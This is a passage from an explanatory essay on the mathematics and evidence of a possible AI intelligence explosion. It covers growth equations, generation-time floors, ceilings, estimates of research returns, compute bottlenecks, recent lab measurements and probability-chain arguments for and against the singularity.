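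p − 1 = β(r − 1),

so the growth exponent is above 1 exactly when the returns ratio is above 1.

Papers use the letter r for both the returns ratio and the growth exponent. Li and colleagues use it for the ratio, λ/β, while the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for the exponent, p. Confusing the two doesn't change the answer to whether progress accelerates, but it can change the predicted speed a lot. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is only 1.3. If the first doubling takes a year, an exponent of 1.3 means that each later doubling takes 81% as long as the one before, and the whole infinite series takes 5.3 years. Mistaking the ratio for the exponent would give a total of two years.

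The step L = CA is a big simplification. Ord points out that it describes an explosion of labour, not of *intelligence*, since the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because they could also work on making AI more intelligent. But AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. If experiments and thinking can't substitute for each other, a growing number of AI researchers would have to share the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to measure this problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

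C needn't stay fixed either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition for faster-than-exponential growth when several fields of research speed each other up and rising output funds more research. A low returns ratio in software alone therefore wouldn't rule out runaway progress.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

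Any solution of dA/dt = kA^p that grows faster than exponentially reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this results from using powers of A and isn't true of all faster-than-exponential growth.

Moravec had come across the problem earlier, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999). He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. When people add knowledge at a steady rate, computers get faster exponentially, as in Moore's law. When computers produce the knowledge, their speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Moravec thought this assumption was too optimistic because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He therefore tried weaker ones. If computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is only exponential. If it rises as the square of knowledge, because there are more computers as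 well as faster ones, growth again becomes infinite in a finite time. He had not yet worked out what happens between these two cases.

Ord's general test is to let the speed of progress be any function f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these small times:

∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

There is a finite-time singularity if this sum is finite and f(A) stays positive all the way up. For dA/dt = A log A the sum is infinite, and the solution is

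A(t) = A₀^(e^t).

The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A grows as an exponential of an exponential. Starting from about 2.7, it reaches 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two and about 530 million after three. Although this growth is very fast, A is finite at every date.

Such an equation could describe real research if each researcher's productivity rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers. But the result is delicate, since squaring the logarithm is enough to bring back the singularity, and a little duplicated effort or difficulty in finding ideas can pull growth below exponential. Ord says this possibility would be little more than an interesting footnote if improvement really were continuous.

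The distinction affects how to read data. Suppose a measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, A rises roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Whether there is a singularity depends on f(A) for arbitrarily large A, so measurements over a limited range can't prove that there will be one or rule it out.

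### Generation time

All the equations above assume that an improvement in AI speeds up research immediately. But somebody first has to design the better system, train it and put it to work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time*, a term he takes from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions.

The first man-made chain reaction shows how much the length of each cycle can matter. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given the same multiplication factor on their own, the reaction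 would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, and the 14 doublings in that time would have taken less than a second and a half at the faster rate. The same arithmetic applies to cycles of AI improvement, though Yudkowsky isn't arguing that AI must behave like uranium.

Now take the growth equation with p = 2 and let improvement come in separate cycles, so that each one adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes

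1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

The continuous version, with the same start and k = 1, becomes infinite after one unit of time. If every cycle takes equally long, the version with cycles stays finite at every date, because only finitely many cycles happen before then and each adds a finite amount. This is true for any function f(A), however fast it grows.

The way round this is for the cycles to get shorter. Ord proves that A becomes infinite in a finite time exactly when two conditions hold:

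- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many cycles.
- The gains in A add up to infinity.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzle about completing infinitely many steps. The generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough for the total time to be finite. If the *n*th cycle takes 1/2ⁿ years, the total is one year, but if it takes 1/n years, the total is infinite, so there is no finite-time singularity. Chalmers's example, in which each gain is half the last, fails the second condition.

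Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two loops, to which we can add numbers. In the first, the *n*th cycle takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A passes 10⁶⁰⁰ in the fourth cycle, after about two units of time, yet there is no singularity. In the second, the *n*th cycle takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. This loop reaches a singularity after about 100 units of time, but after a million cycles, at about 13.5 units of time, A has risen by only 14. For most purposes, the loop without a singularity is far more explosive.

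Li and colleagues reach a similar result without separate cycles. They add a fixed delay to Jones's equation, so that AI labour today depends on the technology of some months ago. With this delay, no returns ratio produces a finite-time singularity, but if the ratio is above 1, the logarithm of A eventually grows exponentially. With a ratio of 2 and a delay of three months, the logarithm eventually doubles about every three months, so a total gain of a hundredfold would become ten thousandfold after one doubling and a hundred millionfold after two. They caution that the result applies to a loop in which all the feedback goes through the delay, so it might not hold if some improvements fed back instantly.

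Ord's examples of improvement cycles range from seconds, for an AI that rewrites the software around its own model, through months, for a better training method, to decades, for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. The fastest cycles change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower cycles continue too. Bigger improvements also don't automatically mean shorter cycles, as *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, also notes. A much better model may take just as long to train.

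### Solomonoff's doublings

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked out an early version of this feedback for computer hardware. The cost of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the size of the computer science community, c, and that somebody spent a steady amount of money on adding artificial members to it. With c = 1 for the human community, his equations combine into

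dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R,

where a is about 0.17 per year and R is the share of a human-sized community that a year's spending would buy at the starting price. The c² makes this very like the growth equation with p = 2. The community becomes infinite after roughly four and a half years if R = 1, 11 years if R = 0.1 and 21 and a half years if R = 0.01. Cutting the budget to a hundredth therefore delays the singularity less than fivefold, because most of the growth comes from cheaper computing, not from the money.

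In Ord's simpler version, AI does the work of improving computers, and the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total is four years, by the same sum as in Chalmers's illustration.

But designing and manufacturing a chip takes some minimum time, however fast the designers think. Suppose no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, as before. The fifth would have taken six weeks, but now it takes three months, and so does every doubling after it.

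| Years from the start | Speed if each doubling takes two years | Speed with feedback and a three-month floor | Speed with feedback and no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3.75 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | Infinite |
| 5 | 4 | 512 | – |
| 10 | 32 | About 540 million | – |

(The speeds count completed doublings only, and start from 1.)

After 3.75 years, growth with the floor is exponential, at a factor of 16 per year. Speed no longer becomes infinite, but computers still become a million times faster in under eight years, compared with 40 years if speed doubled every two years. Growth is exponential here because each cycle doubles the speed. If each cycle added a fixed amount instead, growth would eventually become linear. If the factor itself rose with each cycle, as in the series 1, 2, 6, 42, growth would stay faster than exponential even with the floor.

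### Ceilings

A floor on generation time limits how *fast* AI can improve, but there may also be a limit on how *far* it can improve. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and it couldn't predict chaotic systems for long. Ord lists several ceilings that could come lower than that:

- the best intelligence that the available energy and matter can support;
- the best possible silicon chip;
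- the best possible neural network;
- what the available training data can teach.

An explosion could also stall well before any of these because of a limitation in the system that started it. Yudkowsky sets out a pessimistic argument of this kind as one of several positions. In many search problems, each further step in performance takes a multiple of the computing power that the last one took, so performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. If 1,000 units of work yield a gain of 6.908, reinvesting that gain raises the total gain to just 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

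The simplest equation with a ceiling is the logistic,

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K),

where K is the highest level that A can reach. When A is at 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than an exponential. Halfway up, the growth rate has fallen by half, and it approaches zero near the top. So the early part of the curve reveals very little about where the ceiling is, although this matters enormously. A ceiling at four times the starting level leaves room for two doublings, while one at a thousand times leaves room for ten. A growth exponent below 1, by contrast, doesn't imply a ceiling. Progress under the growth equation can slow down indefinitely without ever stopping.

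*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, improves chip technology or increases chip production. If software reached its limit, progress could still accelerate as AI helped to design better chips and build more factories, though those loops take much longer to complete.

Ord puts the two kinds of limit together into a sequence that he finds plausible:

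0. Human researchers improve AI, and it grows exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI does more and more of the research. The generation time falls towards machine speeds, so growth is faster than exponential.
2. The generation time hits its floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
3. AI approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

The model of a finite-time singularity might fit the second of these periods (phase 1) very well and be useless afterwards.

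Whether an infinite A would be remarkable also depends on what A measures. If an AI fails on one task in a hundred, then one in a thousand, then none, the average number of tasks between failures goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, but the success rate only rises from 99% to 100%. Ord gives the same warning about time horizons, which measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or learn slowly from experience.

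### What a historic acceleration needs

A finite-time singularity in the physical world would need cycles of improvement whose length shrinks towards zero fast enough, with no ceiling on the gains. It is hard to see how any real process could do that, and Ord doubts that anyone who works on these models expects it to happen. Solomonoff didn't expect it either. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He predicted growth by a factor of at least 100 in the last 11 years before the singularity in his model, which he thought would be like presenting people with relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year.

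So even a good argument that intelligence can't become infinite is no reason to think an intelligence explosion is improbable, because doublings every three months would transform the world just as surely if they stopped after the twentieth.

Ord thinks AI progress could bring many of the same dangers even if growth is no faster than exponential. His example is a constant tenfold speed-up, in which AI progress follows the same path as it would have with human researchers but covers ten years of it in each calendar year. This would be dangerous because safety research and public deliberation might not speed up to match.

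A returns ratio below 1 would also allow a large acceleration if automating research gave a big enough initial boost. Suppose that λ = 0.8 and β = 1, so that r and p are both 0.8, and that AI efficiency has been doubling every year. If AI then takes over the research and does the first doubling in a month, each later doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. Although progress slows throughout, the first ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take about 20 months instead of ten years, and progress doesn't fall back to one doubling a year until after about 18 doublings.

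MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) go further in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, with an argument that doesn't rely on the software feedback loop. They argue that once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, we should expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade, even if computing power soon stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly than they do now.

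## How likely is it that those conditions hold?

An explosion driven by software alone depends above all on the returns ratio, which researchers can estimate from past progress in AI. Their estimates fall on both sides of 1. In the most detailed recent attempt, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) splits the ratio in two and finds that current data are not enough to tell whether an explosion would happen.

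### Two conditions instead of one

Jones's equation, which most earlier estimates use, treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore divides AI research into many tasks and lets AI improve in two ways:

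- *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- *Efficiency* is the amount of work AI gets done per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do.

The numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed, and a surplus of one kind of work can't fully make up for a shortage of another.

Suppose that only efficiency improves. AI gets through its own tasks faster and faster, but people still have to do the rest. If there are L human researchers and AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can't raise research capacity above

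L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. If σ is 0, no substitution is possible, and an AI that does 90% of the tasks can make research at most ten times as fast. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so the 0.61 comes from a model of AI and the wider economy.

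If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them. The supply of AI labour doesn't grow, so progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

An explosion therefore requires two returns ratios to be above 1. The efficiency ratio is the r of the simple model. The capability ratio uses doublings of the human limit in the formula instead of doublings of efficiency. In the long run, the lower ratio determines whether progress accelerates.

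### Measuring efficiency and capability

Over a period of steady growth, the efficiency ratio is just the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli puts the growth of efficiency at 0.92 per year on a logarithmic scale, which is a factor of 2.5, and the growth of staff at leading AI laboratories at 0.86, a factor of 2.4. This gives

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four very different measurements. Dividing each of them by 0.86 shows how much depends on the choice.

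| What the measurement tracks | Growth per year | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on a science test | 3.2× | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7× | 1.15 |
| The same for image recognition | 2.5× | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1× | 0.10 |

The cost of running a model gets half the weight because it determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. The other three get a sixth each. The outlier in the last row comes from a study that retrained old network designs with and without particular innovations. It found that most of the efficiency gains since 2012 depended on how much computing power developers used, so some of those gains may have come from growth in computing power, which wouldn't continue in an explosion with a fixed stock of chips.

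Capability is harder to measure because no public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the system completes in half its attempts. The tasks come from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and the horizon on them has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The calculation also depends on how research work is spread across short and long tasks. On the central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to bigger training runs, and gets a capability ratio of 3.45.

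The estimate of how work is spread across tasks rests on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. METR's tasks are also scored automatically and have clearer goals than most real work. But there is a lot of room for error. The capability ratio is still about 1.4 with the most pessimistic spread Tadepalli considers and every other input at its central value.

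### What the 49% means

To see how the uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random sets of values for the six inputs.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency ratio | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability ratio | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws. Only efficiency falls short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%.

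Tadepalli describes 49% as the share of draws that produce an explosion, not the probability of one. The draws come from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, which is noisy and describes the past. Other reasonable choices would change the result. Leaving out the outlying measurement of efficiency, while keeping the relative weights of the other three, raises the central efficiency ratio to 1.26. Counting the computing power that laboratories use for experiments as part of research effort raises the growth of effort from 0.86 to 1.15 per year and lowers the ratio to 0.8. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

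The model also leaves out several things that could matter a great deal. It omits experiments, which could hold progress back. It counts an AI with better research judgement than any human only as a more efficient worker, although some forecasters expect such judgement to drive the explosion. It also assumes that some share of research tasks, however small, always needs people, so AI can never take over completely. In the same equations, full automation would remove the capability condition, but an explosion would still require efficiency to improve fast enough, and that efficiency condition holds in 56% of the draws.

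### Earlier estimates

Most earlier work estimated a single returns ratio, which corresponds to Tadepalli's efficiency ratio. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating idea production*, used the history of chess programs. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, compared how fast efficiency doubled in several fields with how fast research inputs grew. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, relied on image recognition. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made separate estimates for image recognition and language models. Tadepalli compares them all:

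| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Four measurements combined | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

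The estimate for language models has the highest central value and covers the technology that matters most, which is some reason to lean towards expecting an explosion. But it's a single estimate based on a short history, and the chess estimate is evidence against an explosion.

The size of r matters, as well as whether it is above or below 1. In the simplest growth equation with β = 1, if the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, the first ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take about nine years if r is 0.83, four years if it is 1.07 and 13 months if it is 1.89. Growth with r just above 1 is an explosion by definition, but for a long time it would look much like growth with r just below 1.

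### Can extra thinking replace extra experiments?

Whitfill and Wu estimated another elasticity of substitution, between research labour and computing power used for research, to test whether a shortage of chips for experiments would hold back large numbers of artificial researchers.

Suppose that labour and computing power matter equally at first, and AI then multiplies labour by 100 while computing power stays the same. If the elasticity is 2, effective research effort rises 30-fold. If it is 0.5, effort nearly doubles, and even infinite labour couldn't more than double it.

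If the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is the usual one, a returns ratio above 1. If it is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas get *easier* to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, one for each company in each year covered. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If companies can easily substitute computing power for researchers, they should have responded by using much more computing power per researcher. They did, and the estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58.

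Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which research depends on the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of each experiment rose faster than pay, even though chips got cheaper. This version gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

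So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need large experiments or can learn enough from small ones. Neither estimate is very secure. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training in every year, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate also falls from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently, though they describe the two results as qualitatively similar.

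AI might also loosen the constraint by getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. The model includes this kind of prediction but assumes it doesn't improve.

### Weak links in the economy

The best-known version of the bottleneck argument concerns the whole economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat every task as a potential weak link, so the scarcest task limits total output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

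Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated nothing further after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Yet the weak links make future growth accelerate slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy improve like the computer industry, incomes become infinite in the model, but not until about 2060. These projections rely on a history of which tasks firms automated and when. Jones and Tonetti got that history by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call this measurement heroic.

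In the extreme scenario, weak links only delay the explosion in growth, which comes once machines have taken over the last of them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly that could happen. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor notes that Jones's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% by 2040. He predicts at least 30%, because he expects automation to come sooner.

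The argument is weaker against an explosion in AI software than against an explosion in incomes. AI research doesn't require anyone to build houses or care for the elderly, so it has fewer kinds of weak link. Tadepalli's capability ratio measures how quickly the weak links in AI research are disappearing, and at 3.45 they appear to be disappearing fast enough for a software explosion.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

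The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the growth would be fast enough or last long enough. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes the hypothesis to be that machine intelligence will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. He gives five reasons for scepticism:

1. The claim is extraordinary, so it has a low prior and needs very strong evidence.
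2. Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one.
3. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm can run faster but the rest can't, the algorithm can become at most ten times as fast.
4. Resources and physical laws set limits. Some transistors are already only ten times as wide as an atom.
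5. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

Thorstad also challenges the evidence for Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Chalmers pointed out that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person of his time designed nothing important, which suggests that small differences in ability lead to big differences in results. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that returns would stay high through many rounds of improvement. He adds that Turing's skill at design isn't the same as intelligence, since some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers.

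The models above already include Thorstad's second reason, since the returns ratio allows for ideas getting harder to find. We can work the ratio out for his own example, Moore's law. He notes that semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, so keeping the law going took about 18 times as much research effort. That is just over four doublings of effort. In the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, which gives a returns ratio of about 5. Ideas can get much harder to find and still leave r well above 1. (The figure is for chips, though, and software may not be so generous.)

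His bottleneck example uses the formula for the human limit with σ = 0 and α fixed at 90%. If AI keeps taking over more of the work, the limit keeps rising. The evidence on performance is also less discouraging than it looks, at least for chess and Go, because their ratings are on a logarithmic scale. Gaining 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

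Thorstad's objection to Chalmers still stands after these replies, and it applies to every estimate of r. Researchers measured r over a limited period of AI's history, and Tadepalli assumes that the strength of each effect stays constant however advanced AI becomes. If the easy improvements run out after five more doublings, an r of 1.5 today won't keep progress accelerating. That seems a good reason to doubt that an explosion would continue through many orders of magnitude, but it's a much weaker reason to doubt that one could begin.

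### What laboratories and evaluators observe

In late 2025 a sceptic, El Louadi (2025), could still write in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no AI system had ever shown sustained self-improvement and that experiments designed to produce it levelled off after one or two cycles. El Louadi also pointed to MMLU, a test of general knowledge, on which models gained 16.1 points in 2021 but only 3.6 in 2025, despite a huge rise in research spending. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, though, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

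The evidence from 2026 is quite different. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

This is striking, but it does little to settle whether software alone could produce an explosion. Putting 3.6 months into Tadepalli's formula raises the capability ratio from 3.45 to about 4.1 and leaves the efficiency ratio at 1.07. Tadepalli calculated that knowing the growth of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, while knowing the growth of time horizons exactly would remove roughly none. Time horizons measure how long a task AI can do, but we mostly need to know how quickly the cost of doing it is falling.

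The gains are also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, a task that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Research judgement, which may be one of the weak links, seems to be improving more slowly than coding.

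Laboratories have started to publish figures on their own research. In September, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. In a November sequel, OpenAI reported that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% of them, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

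The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over to AI, and they presumably don't hand over work they expect an agent to fail at, so it isn't the share of OpenAI's research that AI can do. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, also reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI labour a day, which fits Tadepalli's view that efficiency is the likelier obstacle.

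METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest anyone has come to observing the feedback loop directly. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement), Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

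We should expect a doubling of speed early in an explosion, but we should also expect one if r is 0.8 and AI has given research a large one-off boost. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether progress keeps accelerating when a laboratory stops adding chips and staff, which no leading laboratory has tried. *What Improves, Who Drives It* also emphasises that better models are not necessarily better at producing further improvements.

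### Would an explosion be a fluke?

If we treat the odds of an explosion as roughly even, then by Rescher's formula it would be only half as lucky or unlucky as an equally important event that had almost no chance of happening. The odds of an explosion by *any* route could be higher, because Tadepalli's model assumes that AI never helps produce more or better chips.

The returns ratio may be a fixed fact, though, unlike the result of a coin toss. The even odds would then reflect only our ignorance, and neither a ratio of 2 nor one of 0.5 would be lucky in Pritchard's sense.

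If r were very close to 1, however, small choices could decide whether an explosion happens. At Tadepalli's central estimate, a policy that lowered the efficiency ratio by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model. A small change could then have prevented an explosion that did happen, even if it had been likely.

A sceptic can't show from the measured returns alone that an explosion would be a fluke, in the sense of very unlikely. They also need something else, such as the very low prior Thorstad proposes or a list of other things that all have to happen first.

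## Does a long list of necessary steps make the singularity, or disaster, improbable?

One way to argue that the singularity is improbable is to list everything that has to happen first, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates, as Longrich did for the evolution of intelligence. People who doubt that AI will cause a disaster argue the same way. The multiplication is valid, but the result can depend as much on how someone divides the future into steps as on what they know about it.

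### Nielsen's three probabilities

The physicist Michael Nielsen applied the method to Vinge's version of the singularity. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, splits it into three events:

- **A:** Within 100 years, people build computers at least as intelligent as humans.
- **B:** Those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence until it is far above ours.
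- **C:** This transforms the world so much that the human era ends.

C can't happen without B, and B can't happen without A, so

P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B).

Nielsen asked which probabilities a reasonable person could hold, given how little anyone understood about brains or machine intelligence. He didn't defend particular values, but he thought that putting A at 1% or 99%, for example, would take an insight nobody had.

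| | A | B, given A | C, given B | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme sceptic | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Moderate sceptic | 20% | 20% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Moderate enthusiast | 80% | 80% | 80% | 51% |
| Extreme enthusiast | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |

The extremes differ by a factor of more than 300, so the method hardly settles the question. Nielsen argued that even the extreme sceptic ends up at 1 in 500, which is a high probability for the end of the human era. AI has advanced a great deal since 2011, and if we now treat A as certain, the range becomes 2% to 81%, which is a tenfold rise for the sceptic but only a small one for the enthusiast.

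One of Nielsen's readers suggested adding a step between B and C, that the machines care about the physical world and don't retreat into virtual worlds of their own. Nielsen replied that this would change nothing, because the two new probabilities must multiply to the old P(C given B). The reader answered that someone who thought 20% to 90% was reasonable for every step would now get 4% to 81% for the pair. Both were right, because splitting a step can easily change people's estimate of its probability without changing the probability itself.

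### Ten conditions for 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, used a much longer chain and got a much lower answer. They multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions and got 0.4%. Their definition requires AI to do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labour. This excludes superhuman AI that costs more than human workers, and cheap AI that does only some kinds of work well.

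| Condition, given the earlier ones | Estimate | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | Much likelier than in 2023 |
| AI can learn new tasks faster than humans do | 40% | Strong progress where a computer can check the answers |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | Costs are falling fast |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | Open |
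| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Growing, but open |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Holding so far |
| AI itself doesn't cause a long delay | 90% | Holding so far |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | Holding so far |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | Holding so far |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | Holding so far |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | |

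Events have tested the first three conditions most. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote, GPT-4 was new, and one of them thought it was clear that nobody had the algorithms yet. The time horizons METR measures on software tasks have since grown enormously, though this is little evidence about physical work. The cost condition, the least likely of the ten, required efficiency to improve by about five orders of magnitude. If costs keep falling by a factor of 3.2 a year, the rate Tadepalli used for the cost of reaching a fixed score on a science test, that will take about ten years, half the time allowed.

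The last five conditions have held for three and a half of the twenty years, but this is weak evidence. If the danger is spread evenly over the period, the chance of avoiding all five derailments has risen only from 38% to about 45%.

Even if the first three conditions were certain, the probabilities of the other seven would multiply to about 10%. But AI that could cheaply learn nearly any task would also help design robots and chip factories, so some of those seven estimates should rise too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this, and that their estimates for some conditions would otherwise have been far lower. An intelligence explosion in software also wouldn't need the robots, so the 0.4% figure is not an estimate of its probability.

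A critic in the online discussion of the paper raised a deeper problem. Suppose we add up five independent quantities, each equally likely to be above or below its average. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their sum is above average is 1 in 2 (if they follow a bell curve), because a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. Similarly, algorithms much better than the brain's could make up for expensive chips. The reply was that the paper multiplies conditional probabilities, but this doesn't answer the objection. In the example, the correct conditional probability at every step is 1 in 2, and multiplying them still gives 1 in 32, which is not the chance that the sum is above average.

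### Carlsmith's six premises

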